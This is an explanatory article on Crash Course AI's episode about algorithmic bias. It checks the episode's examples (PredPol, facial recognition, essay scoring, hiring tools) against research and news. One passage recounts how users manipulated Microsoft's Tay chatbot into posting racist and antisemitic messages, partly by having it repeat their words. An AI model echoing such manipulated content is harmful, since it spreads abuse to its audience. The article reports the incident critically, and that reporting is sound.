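# Algorithmic bias and fairness in Jabrils' Crash Course AI episode

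## What does the episode say algorithmic bias is, and where does it come from?

Crash Course's *Algorithmic Bias and Fairness #18* is an eleven-minute educational video about how artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to treat some groups of people unfairly. It came out on 13 December 2019 as part of *Crash Course Artificial Intelligence*, a 20-episode series that ran from August to December that year. Crash Course, a YouTube channel that the brothers John and Hank Green started in 2012, made the series with PBS Digital Studios, the web-video arm of the American public broadcaster PBS.

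The presenter is Jabril Ashe, better known as Jabrils, who appears with a robot called John-Green-bot. freeCodeCamp, a charity that teaches programming, describes Jabrils as an independent game developer who has a popular YouTube channel and has made a five-hour programming course. Three academics are credited as the writers. Lana Yarosh studies human-computer interaction at the University of Minnesota, and Yonatan Bisk works with robots at Carnegie Mellon University, according to GeekWire. The third, Tim Weninger, works in computer science at the University of Notre Dame, according to his profile in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The credits are for the whole series and don't list who wrote each episode.

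Crash Course addresses the series to both developers and non-developers. AI4K12's *Crash Course Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a list of teaching resources, gives the level as middle school and up, but according to Class Central, a catalogue of online courses, the series follows a university-level curriculum. Class Central also says that by the end viewers should understand the causes of algorithmic bias and be able to audit datasets for several of them. Auditing here means checking a system's data or results for differences between groups.

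Popular introductions to AI have seldom covered the subject in much depth. *Visions of a Discipline* (Engelmann, Choksi and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 20 most watched introductory AI courses on YouTube and found no meaningful engagement with ethical or social problems. The courses totalled about 92 hours and had been viewed by close to 50 million people. The study included only videos of 15 minutes or longer, so this episode was too short for the sample, and the finding is about other courses rather than this series.

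### How a system learns from examples

Regular viewers know the basic vocabulary by episode 18. In the opening episode, Crash Course's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), Jabrils calls a machine artificially intelligent if it can interpret data, potentially learn from them, and use that knowledge to adapt and achieve specific goals. He demonstrates this with a program that is given photographs, some of him and some not, and then decides whether a new photograph shows him.

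Those photographs are the training data, the examples from which a system learns to make predictions. Naming a face counts as a prediction, even though it isn't about the future. Each photograph needs a label that gives the right answer. The possible answers ("Jabrils" and "not Jabrils") are the classes, and a feature is any recorded property that the program can use to choose between them. Strictly, an algorithm is a set of instructions, but Jabrils, like many people, also uses the word for the finished system.

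Such a program can draw only on its examples. This limitation is played as a joke when Jabrils asks John-Green-bot why anyone would pick a bagel over a doughnut and the robot answers "You are Jabril." In episode 18, the same limitation is the root of algorithmic bias, because any gap or slant in the examples carries over into the predictions.

### Bias and discrimination

Jabrils begins episode 18 by defining algorithmic bias as AI systems copying or even exaggerating the biases in the world. He says this happens because people create algorithms, and algorithms use people's data.

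He then puts in a word for bias in general. Human brains look for patterns because patterns save effort, and a person who has only ever seen tiny dogs may find a Great Dane unnatural. Nobody suffers from this. Trouble starts when people fail to acknowledge exceptions to a pattern, or when they start treating certain groups unfairly. Jabrils therefore separates bias, "which we all have", from discrimination, "which we can prevent". To show where society draws the line he turns to protected classes, which are characteristics, such as race, gender or age, on which the law forbids discrimination in areas like jobs and housing. (The word "class" has a legal meaning here. It does not refer to the classes in training data, although a dataset may well sort people by race or gender.)

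If bias comes with all pattern-finding, nobody should expect to build a system entirely free of it, and much of the work lies in controlling what people do with the output. Separating bias from acting on it is a sensible starting point, but this is harder with software than with people. A person can have an expectation about a group and choose not to act on it, whereas an automated prediction often determines the decision, because somebody bought the system to act on its predictions.

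### Data that copies society

Jabrils lists five sources of algorithmic bias and traces all of them to data. The most familiar is training data that reflect hidden biases in society. In recent news articles and books, "nurse" more often refers to a woman and "programmer" to a man, and a system trained on those texts learns the association. Jabrils gives the real example of Google's image search, where "nurse" returns mostly women and "programmer" mostly men. A search for "programmer 1960" returns many more women, which he offers as a sign that such associations change over time. AI systems are poor at detecting such changes and may pass the old associations on to their users.

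This example doesn't quite fit Jabrils' later statement that the common theme of algorithmic bias is systems trying to make good predictions and making mistakes. A search engine that shows mostly female nurses may accurately reflect the pattern in its data. The objection is to the effect of repeating that pattern, which better accuracy would not address.

Jabrils warns that leaving race and gender out of the data does not fix algorithmic bias, because of correlated features. He uses that term for the missing characteristic, which "emerges" from the data although nobody recorded it, but the term is easier to follow if it refers to the recorded information that reveals the characteristic. His examples are zip codes, which can reveal race because many parts of the United States remain extremely segregated, and purchase records, which can reveal gender. He also mentions a controversial 2017 paper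 that linked sexual orientation to characteristics of people's profile photographs.

Deleting the race column from training data does not remove the influence of race, because other features can carry some of the same information. Suppose a lender's staff used to turn down Black applicants more often than equally qualified white ones, and the lender now trains a system on those decisions with the race column deleted. If nine in ten residents of one local zip code are Black and nine in ten residents of the next are white, the old refusals will still cluster in the first zip code, and the system will learn to mark down anyone who lives there. Most of the people marked down will be Black, along with a few of their white neighbours. The system doesn't need to work out an applicant's race, because the zip code helps to predict what the staff would have decided. Deleting the zip code as well may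 not help much if shopping habits or some other feature carries part of the same information.

### Too few examples

Training data are unbalanced when they include too few examples of a group for an algorithm to make accurate predictions about it. Jabrils says that many facial recognition systems learn from far more white faces than faces of other races. His real example is a passport photo checker that warned people if they had blinked. It had a lot of trouble with photos of people of Asian descent, and would have asked them to retake the picture repeatedly. He also imagines a programmer who gets a job working on a drone for IBM and finds that it has trouble recognising a face with dark skin.

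Jabrils does not go into the mechanism, but a hypothetical example can show it. Developers usually train a system to make as few errors as possible over all its examples. A system that is right about 891 of 900 photographs from one group and only 60 of 100 from another has an overall accuracy of 95.1%, but it fails on 40% of the smaller group. Because most of the examples come from the larger group, training does little to correct those failures, and a developer who looks only at overall accuracy will not see them.

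In this account, the harm comes from a lack of data, so it can occur even if no one is prejudiced and the data contain no prejudiced decisions. This differs from the image searches, where there is plenty of data but the pattern in it causes the problem.

### Easy measures for difficult qualities

Some qualities are hard to express as numbers. Jabrils asks whether anyone could rate a relationship with a sibling, when a person may love their sibling, hate the mess, enjoy cooking together and resent their parents' comparisons all at once. Developers who need a number anyway tend to settle for a stand-in measure, something easy to count that they use in place of what matters.

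The real case is automated scoring of essays in standardised tests such as the SAT and the GRE, which American students take to enter college and graduate school. Good writing depends on clarity, structure and creativity, but according to Jabrils, the scoring systems concentrated on sentence length, vocabulary and grammar because these are easier to measure. People can exploit this difference. Students from MIT wrote a program that produced meaningless essays, and the systems gave them high scores. Jabrils suggests that a test-taker might do something similar by memorising parts of a "template" essay and ignoring the question.

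Jabrils attributes all this to the training data, which seems only partly right. Somebody had to decide that sentence length was an adequate measure of essay quality, and training on more essays would not have changed that decision.

Writers on the subject often use "proxy" for both correlated features and stand-in measures, which causes confusion. A correlated feature such as a zip code lets race influence a loan decision, where it should play no part. When sentence length is the stand-in measure for good writing, it replaces the quality that should have decided the grade. To find correlated features, a developer has to ask what else the inputs reveal about a person. Checking a stand-in measure means asking whether the score tracks the quality people care about, and a system could pass one of these checks and fail the other.

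### Feedback loops and sabotage

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from. Jabrils uses the engineers' term "positive feedback loop" and explains that "positive" means only that the loop amplifies what happened before, whether or not that is good.

His real-life example is PredPol, a system that predicts crime for police departments. In his account, its training data reflected housing segregation and past police bias, so it sent officers more often to neighbourhoods where many racial minorities lived. Arrests there rose, and the new arrest data went back into the system, which then predicted even more drug arrests in the same places. Other neighbourhoods may have had crime too, but with no officers there to make arrests, the system got no data about it.

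In an invented example, two neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug crime, but the records begin with 12 arrests in one and 8 in the other. The police patrol only the neighbourhood with more recorded arrests, and make ten arrests there each month. After three months the records show 42 arrests in the first and 8 in the second, so the first appears to have about five times as much drug crime. Even if every arrest was correct, the records are not a reliable way to compare crime in the two neighbourhoods.

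In Jabrils' analogy, a new school principal who wants to raise average grades puts the weakest students on a watchlist and checks their homework every week. The principal punishes them whenever they slip, while other students can skip homework unnoticed because of their past record. Jabrils leaves viewers to judge whether that is fair.

The remaining source of bias is people deliberately tampering with training data. Jabrils compares two Microsoft chatbots that learned from conversations with the public. By his count, Xiaoice, released in China in 2014, held over 40 million conversations without incident. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in the United States in 2016. Tay learned from conversation threads and from games in which users could get it to repeat their words. Within 12 hours of its release, after a coordinated attack, it was posting violent, sexist, antisemitic and racist messages.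 Jabrils concludes that if people can manipulate AI systems this way, everyone should treat algorithmic predictions with some skepticism.

### HireMe!, an invented hiring tool

Jabrils illustrates the harm these mistakes can do with a story about HireMe!, a fictional system that recommends job applicants to companies. (In the first episode of the series, he briefly mentioned that AI might screen a job application before a human sees it.) HireMe!'s customer, a magazine called *Robots Weekly*, is also fictional, and Jabrils names no real hiring tool in the episode. The story can therefore show how a fault might arise, but it is not evidence that any company's software has it.

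John-Green-bot applies for an editorial job at the magazine *Robots Weekly*. By chance, the last two people named John there were fired, and another three Johns did not make it through the hiring process. HireMe! finds the pattern and predicts that John-Green-bot has only a 24% chance of being employed at the company in three years. The hiring manager sees this and rejects the application. The rejection is added to the system's data about Johns, which lowers the predicted odds for the next John who applies.

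Jabrils gives no formula for the 24%, but a textbook method for estimating chances from very few cases shows how such an estimate can fall with each rejection. The method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With five Johns, none still employed, the estimated chance is one in seven, or about 14%. Counting John-Green-bot's rejection as another failure lowers it to one in eight, and the next rejection lowers it to one in nine, even though no one has observed another John at work.

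Jabrils does not quite spell out the most instructive part of the story, which is that the system cannot learn when it has wrongly rejected someone. Only two of the five original Johns ever worked at the magazine. The other three were rejected, and the rejections show only what the company decided, not how well those applicants would have performed. John-Green-bot might have been an excellent editor, but the company never observes how a rejected applicant performs. Worse, HireMe! predicts whether someone will be employed at the company, so rejecting an applicant makes a low prediction come true. If HireMe! had wrongly recommended a bad editor, the magazine would have found out within months. It would not find out that it had rejected a good one unless it sometimes hired people against the system's advice.

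Jabrils notes that people named John are not a protected class, but that the same thing could happen to other groups. Yet his account of correlated features suggests that a system marking down Johns already marks down a group made up almost entirely of men, even if nobody recorded gender.

In a variation on the story, HireMe! may find that older applicants tend to know less about digital technologies and so suggest younger ones, though it cannot always explain why. Jabrils objects that this recommendation illegally discriminates on age, and that the implied link might not be true anyway. John-Green-bot is almost 40, runs a robot blog and is active in Nerdfighteria, the Green brothers' online fan community. Even if older applicants did know less about technology on average, the legal objection would still hold. The average would also be weak evidence about any particular applicant, and the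 magazine could simply ask what the applicant knows.

Jabrils leaves it to the people who use HireMe! to check that its recommendations are fair and to adjust the algorithm if they are not. A manager at *Robots Weekly* would at least know what to look for when checking for age bias. But to notice the problem with the Johns, the manager would first have to suspect that a name could matter, and the company's own records would seem to confirm that the system had been right.

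## Do its real-world examples hold up?

HireMe! is fiction, but Jabrils takes most of his other cases from real events. PredPol matters most because it is his only real example of a feedback loop. His explanation of the loop is sound, but he gets some important facts about PredPol wrong.

### Where police used PredPol, and for what

According to Crash Course's script, many large cities, including Los Angeles and Chicago, have used "PredPol's drug crime prediction algorithm" since 2012. Los Angeles police did start using PredPol around 2011, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. But they used it to forecast property crimes, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020).

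PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, denied in 2016 that the company predicted drug crimes. He told Mic, for *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that police can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods. But *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an investigation by The Markup and Gizmodo, found that Boone County in Indiana, Niles in Illinois, Piscataway in New Jersey and Clovis in California used PredPol to predict drug crimes between 2018 and 2021. Piscataway alone received nearly 9,600 of these predictions. MacDonald said that the company advised against predicting drug crimes but let police departments decide. Piscataway's police chief could not recall any such advice. Police did therefore use PredPol to predict drug crimes, but Jabrils names the wrong cities.

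The Chicago example seems to confuse PredPol with another system. PredPol marks places on a map, whereas the city's best-known system, the Strategic Subject List, rated people. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the list and a successor model estimated how likely someone was to become the victim or the offender in a shooting. The police received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop them. Chicago used HunchLab, a competitor of PredPol, to forecast where crime would happen, according to the Chicago Police Department and the Bureau of Justice Assistance, a federal agency. The 38 PredPol users that The Markup studied include Elgin, a Chicago suburb, but not Chicago itself. That list may be incomplete, so Chicago could still have had a contract, but these records contain no evidence of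 one.

The confusion is understandable because news reports often grouped the systems together. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, for example, is mostly about PredPol and lists Chicago among 20 cities with "a predictive policing system".

Chicago's own list would have made a good example of a different kind of harm. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016) describes Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no record of violence, who learned he was on the list when a police officer came to his door to warn him. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that the scores also appeared in arrest records and that police used them to choose targets for busts. Chicago shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, six weeks before the episode came out.

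### The Oakland simulation

Jabrils' account of drug arrests closely resembles a simulation that Kristian Lum and William Isaac published in 2016. They worked with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights questions. The simulation covered Oakland, California, which did not use PredPol.

Lum and Isaac took the algorithm from a study that PredPol's founders had published. It divides a city into small squares and treats crime rather like earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely. For each square, the predicted rate of incidents at time *t* is

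λ(t) = μ + Σ θωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's usual rate, and the sum adds a contribution for each past incident, which happened at time tᵢ. Each contribution is largest just after the incident and then fades at a speed set by ω. Over time, each incident adds a total of θ expected incidents to the forecast. The formula doesn't use race, but it also leaves out any crime the police didn't record.

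The researchers gave the algorithm Oakland's 2010 drug crime records and had it predict drug crime for every day of 2011. They also estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with census data. By their estimates, drug use was spread widely across the city, but the algorithm's predictions were concentrated in West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and not white. Police following the predictions would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, Science News reported, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

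In a second experiment, Lum and Isaac assumed that sending police to the chosen areas would raise recorded crime there by 20%, and fed the extra incidents back into the algorithm. This greatly increased the algorithm's confidence in its original choices, according to Mic. The experiment shows how the loop would work if patrols had that effect, but because the 20% was not measured, it doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

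People do not always use drugs at home, so the study's map of where users live may not show where drug crime happens. Lum answered this objection in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, saying that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing, and that most drug use takes place indoors, in private homes or at social events. This reasonably defends the map as an approximation, but the exact size of the disparity remains uncertain.

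Critics also pointed out that PredPol learns from crime reports, not just arrests, and that the company does not predict drug crime. Lum answered that the Oakland data did include reports that led to no arrest. The researchers had chosen drug crime because health surveys offer a separate estimate to compare with police records. They were making a general argument about police data and did not mean to single out PredPol. Jabrils presents their argument as a description of what PredPol had done in particular cities, which the simulation cannot support.

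### How a head start becomes a runaway loop

Whether a loop grows depends on how police use the forecast. Suppose areas A and B have equal crime, but the records start with 60 incidents in A and 40 in B, and every patrol records one incident wherever it goes.

If police divide their patrols in proportion to the records, the next patrol has a 60% chance of going to A. A's expected record is then 60.6 incidents out of 101, which is still 60%. The share stays the same at every later step, so after 100 patrols the expected totals are 120 and 80. The original error persists but does not grow. If police instead always patrol the area with more records, as in the earlier example with 12 and 8 arrests, all 100 new incidents come from A. The totals are then 160 and 40, giving A 80% of the records. After 1,000 patrols it would have about 96%.

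In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) modelled the proportional version as draws from an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each area. The colour drawn decides where the officer goes. The ball then goes back, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. When crime is equal in both areas, the long-run share of each colour depends on chance and on the number of balls at the start. If the urn starts with 60 balls of one colour and 40 of the other, the first colour's long-run share averages 60%, and individual runs typically end within about five percentage points of that. The share does not tend towards the correct 50%, however long the process runs.

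Even when patrols are assigned in proportion to recorded crime, they concentrate in one area if the crime rates differ. If a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, B's share of new records is always slightly larger than its share of existing ones. Starting from equal records, B supplies 11 of every 21 new incidents on average, or about 52%. That raises its share of patrols, which further raises its share of records. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run B receives practically all the patrols, although it has only slightly more crime.

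Their correction is to discard some of the incidents police find, with a larger share discarded in areas that officers visit more often. In the 60/40 example, 60% of patrols go to A and the system keeps 40% of the incidents they find there, while 40% go to B and it keeps 60%. The system then adds records for both areas at the same rate (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 per patrol), and the totals gradually approach an even split.

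Ensign and colleagues tested this with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data, comparing the two areas with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the top area should have received 56.7% of the patrols split between them. When the only data were incidents discovered by police, the uncorrected urn model eventually sent every patrol to that area, while the corrected one settled near the right share. Adding incidents reported by residents weakened the runaway effect but did not remove it. The correction also helped when they applied it to PredPol's algorithm, though the predictions remained noisy.

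All this assumes that officers and residents record crime in proportion to its true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reporting is uneven and that this might make their correction fail. Discarding records can undo the effect of patrolling one area more often, but it cannot add crimes that nobody reported or discovered.

### What happened with real patrols

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, a study by PredPol's founders (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), used a randomised trial, which gave them better data than a simulation could provide. The trial ran in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. Either the algorithm or a human analyst, picked at random, had chosen the boxes, and the officers did not know which.

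The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the boxes and days when it didn't. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but the boxes it chose also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower on the algorithm's days in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%.

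This is the best evidence in PredPol's favour, but it addresses a narrower question than the one Jabrils raises. It compares the algorithm with human analysts, so if the analysts' choices were already biased, an equally biased algorithm would pass. The trial also covered only burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Victims usually report these crimes themselves, so patrols have less influence on the data. Officers have more discretion over drug crime, and Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if police apply such a system to crimes of that kind or to arrests.

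According to The Markup, another 2018 paper, from a team led by one of PredPol's founders, found that the system would have led police in Indianapolis to patrol Latino residents two to four times as much as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The team found an adjustment that reduced the gap but made the system less accurate. Jabrils tells viewers that people are now making more effort to monitor and adjust systems like PredPol, but the company did not adopt this adjustment. MacDonald said this was because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

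In 2021, The Markup and Gizmodo published the first large-scale outside analysis of PredPol's real predictions, using 5.9 million that the company had left on an unsecured server. In 32 of 38 jurisdictions, the neighbourhoods with the most predictions had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 28, the neighbourhoods with the fewest predictions had a higher share of white residents. The overall relationship was fairly weak. On a scale from −1 to 1, the median correlation between a neighbourhood's number of predictions and its Black population was 0.16, and −0.26 for its white population.

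MacDonald's explanation was that people in the targeted areas reported more crime. That may well be true, but crime reports are skewed too. Federal surveys have repeatedly found that white victims of violent crime are less likely to report it to the police than Black or Latino victims. A system that learns only from victims' reports can therefore still send too many patrols to Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

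The investigation found much less evidence of a feedback loop. Almost no department would say how its officers had responded to predictions. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime that day. The predictions fell mostly where police already made many arrests, so the software may have reproduced existing policing patterns without making them worse. Jabrils' claim that arrests rose because PredPol sent officers to these neighbourhoods remains unproven.

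The loop could hardly have started in at least one city. Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, told The Markup for *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) that they had never used PredPol to direct patrols. Of 23,631 predictions for the city in 2018, fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%. Most were bound to fail, since the software made about 80 predictions a day in a city that never recorded more than 22 crimes in one day. The episode doesn't mention that PredPol could be of little use to the police as well as unfair to the neighbourhoods it targeted.

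Jabrils was right that PredPol was still in use in December 2019, but Los Angeles dropped it four months later. BuzzFeed News reported that the police chief blamed the financial effects of the pandemic rather than activists' concerns. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, and by September 2023 it was preparing to close at the end of that year. SoundThinking, which already owned HunchLab, hired Geolitica's engineers and bought some of its technology, but said it had not bought any crime-prediction code. In July 2026, the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* still described predictive policing as one of the most debated strategies in American policing.

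### Faces

The passport story is probably about Richard Lee, a New Zealander of Asian descent. In December 2016, New Zealand's online photo checker rejected his picture because it registered his open eyes as closed. Officials said the error message was generic and that up to a fifth of photos submitted online failed for various reasons. The incident was real, but one rejected photo is weak evidence for Jabrils' claim that the system had a lot of trouble with people of Asian descent.

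Jabrils introduces the IBM drone with "let's say", so it is best read as a hypothetical example, though it may draw on experience. Similar problems were well documented when the episode came out. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at MIT, told Congress in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019) that face-analysis software had failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask.

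In a 2018 study called Gender Shades, Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial products that labeled faces as male or female. IBM's had the largest gap, with accuracy 34.4 percentage points lower for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, according to *The influential project that sparked the end of IBM’s facial recognition program* (Rivero, 2020). But finding a face in a picture, as a drone might need to do, and identifying whose face it is are different tasks from labeling its gender, and a system could do well at one and badly at another.

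By the time of the episode, IBM had already tried to fix the problem. A follow-up study in January 2019 showed that all the companies in Gender Shades had changed their products to reduce the disparities. The same month, IBM released a collection of a million photos of varied faces, but this created another problem because it had taken them from the photo site Flickr without asking the photographers or the people pictured. IBM removed its face-detection tool from public sale in September 2019 and left facial recognition altogether in June 2020.

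On 19 December 2019, six days after the episode, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, published tests of how accurately 189 algorithms from 99 developers identified faces. Many of the algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to mistake one person for another when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white. The gap varied greatly between algorithms, and some of those developed in China did not show it for East Asian faces. Jabrils' explanation, that systems learn from too few faces of some groups, fits that pattern well. Because these results are from 2019, they are weak evidence of how accurate products on sale in 2026 are.

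### Essays, chatbots and profile photos

Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, built the nonsense-essay program, BABEL, with students from MIT and Harvard in 2014. It could produce an essay from just a few keywords.

Jabrils is only half right about the tests. The GRE did use a program called e-rater, but alongside a human reader, so a meaningless essay would still have had to get past a person. ETS, the organisation behind the GRE, later developed a filter to catch BABEL's essays. Human readers scored the SAT essay. The SAT dropped its optional essay for most students in 2021.

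Jabrils' account of the chatbots follows Microsoft's public apology of March 2016, but he says Xiaoice had held 40 million conversations, while Microsoft said about 40 million people were using it. The phrase "coordinated attack by a subset of people" is also Microsoft's. The company said the attackers had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. Jabrils' explanation that they biased its data covers only part of what happened, because some of the offensive posts were Tay repeating what users told it to say, which requires no learning.

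By 2019, it was also no longer accurate to say that Xiaoice had caused no incidents. In 2017, the Chinese company Tencent removed it from a messaging service after it gave answers that users considered unpatriotic, including that its "China dream" was to go to America.

For the 2017 paper on sexual orientation, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained a system on photos from a dating site and reported that it could distinguish gay from straight people more accurately than human judges could. Critics replied that the system may have used grooming, glasses and camera angles rather than the faces themselves, although even those cues could reveal something a person had not chosen to disclose.

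## Would its remedies work?

Jabrils' advice at the end of the episode is mostly about attitude. He says people should expect algorithms to be biased and question a recommendation instead of accepting it because "the computer said so". He asks for transparency, meaning the ability to examine a system's inputs and outputs to see why it made a recommendation. He suggests collecting more training data on protected classes and comparing a system's recommendations for different groups. As with HireMe!, he wants people to keep checking the results. He also mentions a proposal to test algorithms for "side effects" before use, as drug companies test medicines.

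Jabrils admits that deep learning systems are hard to interpret because they pass data through hidden layers, which are stages of calculation between input and output whose numbers have no obvious meaning. He also admits that people in protected classes may not want to share personal information, because it feels like a violation of privacy or because someone might use it to target them.

Hidden layers matter less than Jabrils suggests, at least for detecting discrimination. Anyone who can run a hiring system can submit the same application with two different names or dates of birth and compare the scores, without understanding the layers. The usual obstacle is that a rejected applicant can't run the employer's software. The reluctance to hand over data is harder to overcome, and the next episode shows how much depends on it.

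### The cat-and-dog experiment

In Crash Course's *Cats vs Dogs?* (2019), released a week later, Jabrils builds a program to decide which pet would make him happy. He surveys 30 people who own one cat or one dog. The features are whether the pet is cuddly, soft, quiet and energetic, and the label is whether it makes its owner happy most of the time. To avoid favouring either animal, he doesn't tell the program which one each person owns. His neural network has one hidden layer of four neurons, the units that do the calculating, and it goes through the training data 1,000 times.

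Jabrils holds back some of the answers as a test set, to see how the program does on examples it has not learned from. It gets 100% of the test answers right and 85% of the training answers. But when he enters pets from adoption websites, it rejects one that is cuddly, soft, quiet and not very energetic, and recommends one that is energetic but not cuddly, soft or quiet. After a few more tries, he notices that it recommends almost every dog and hardly any cats.

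He traces this to two faults in his data. He surveyed people in a park, where he met mostly dog owners. None of the few cats in the survey was energetic, so every energetic pet was a dog, and energy became a correlated feature that helped identify dogs. Owners of energetic pets were usually happy, while the happiness of calmer pets' owners varied. The cat owners were very happy, so most of the unhappy owners of calm pets must have had dogs, and the program rated cats lower because they resembled those dogs.

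Jabrils doesn't give the counts, but made-up counts can reproduce his scores. Suppose the survey covers 18 energetic dogs with happy owners, nine calm dogs with unhappy owners and three calm cats with happy owners. Only three of the 12 calm pets have happy owners, so a program that uses only energy will reject all 12, and the cats will be its only mistakes. If Jabrils picks ten of the 30 pets at random for the test set, there is a 28% chance that it contains no cats. In that case, the program gets all ten test answers right and 17 of the 20 training answers, or 85%.

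A bigger test set would probably have included a cat or two, but the program could still have scored well, because in this example it identifies 90% of all the pets correctly while getting every cat wrong. No test drawn from the survey could show how the program treats an energetic cat, because the survey had none. Testing is a good way to catch a program that has only memorised its training examples, but it cannot reveal that the training and test examples misrepresent the world in the same way.

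Jabrils found the problem only when he separated the answers by animal, which he could do because he had recorded who owned which animal. Without that record, he could not have confirmed his suspicion about cats. This is the best argument for his advice to collect data on protected classes. A developer can withhold such data from the model and still use them to check its results.

### Fixing the pet program

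Jabrils proposes two fixes but does not try either on screen. One is to collect new data from equal numbers of cat and dog owners. In the example above, that could mean adding 24 more calm cats with happy owners. Then 27 of the 36 calm pets would have happy owners, so the program would recommend every calm pet. It would be right about all the cats but wrong about the nine calm dogs, which it used to judge correctly. Equal numbers are not enough here because the program can't distinguish a calm cat from a calm dog by energy alone. In a real survey, the other answers might help tell them apart, and a wider search would probably find some energetic cats.

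His other fix is to drop "energetic", since he doesn't need an energetic pet, so the program could no longer use energy to pick out dogs. But unless the remaining answers were informative, it also couldn't distinguish good pets from bad ones, and would recommend them all because most owners are happy. Another feature, such as "quiet", might also indicate which animal it is, as with zip codes and shopping habits. Jabrils warns that developers often have to keep a troublesome feature because they can't measure anything else.

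Jabrils ends with questions that developers should ask, including whether they are optimising the right thing. He probably isn't, because his program predicts whether pets make their current owners happy, which is only a stand-in for whether one would make him happy.

### People as a check on hiring software

Jabrils could have used a real hiring tool as his example instead of HireMe! In October 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental system for rating CVs. *Invisible Filters* (2025), a study of language models in hiring, recounts that the system had learned from mostly male hiring data and marked down CVs with terms such as "women's chess club". According to Reuters, Amazon made the system neutral to particular terms but could not be sure that it would not discriminate in other ways. Jabrils' account of correlated features implies the same risk. Developers caught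 the bias, but they could study the system's behaviour across many CVs. A manager who sees one recommendation at a time has much less evidence of bias.

The role of such managers is central to *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit over hiring software. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday for discrimination in 2023, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Mobley says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him, Hale reported in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (2026). More than 15,000 people have since joined the part of the case about age. The plaintiffs also want to bring claims about race, sex, age and disability on behalf of applicants nationwide.

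Workday asked the court on 10 November 2026 to stop the applicants from suing as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and the court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. Workday argues that recruiters and managers at each employer choose whom to reject. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. But most job applications fail anyway, and the comparison doesn't show whether they failed more often with the feature on.

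The case also shows how missing data can hinder testing for bias. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the records obtained for the lawsuit don't include it. Thousands of people are therefore making an age discrimination claim that nobody has yet tested against data on age.

Workday's defence relies on people judging the software's suggestions for themselves. In one survey, 80% of organisations that used AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

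In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how independent that review is. They gave 528 people in the United States a job description, five CVs and four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two were white, and the other two were both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, partly to disguise the study's purpose. Participants chose once without AI and then three times with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked similar CVs.

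For well-paid jobs, participants working without AI chose more white than non-white candidates 49% of the time. This share rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white ones. When the AI moderately favoured white candidates, the share was 75%, almost the same as the AI's own rate of 74%.

These percentages are easy to misread because a shortlist of three qualified candidates had to include two from one group and one from the other. When participants chose without AI, each qualified candidate had roughly a 75% chance of an interview. With severe bias towards white candidates, white candidates had about a 95% chance and non-white candidates about 55%. With moderate bias, the chances were about 88% and 63%.

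Since the four candidates were equally good, participants lost nothing by following the AI. The experiment doesn't show that they would have passed over someone who was clearly better. But employers often choose between similar applicants, and a biased suggestion can easily go unnoticed when they do. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, told the University of Washington, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

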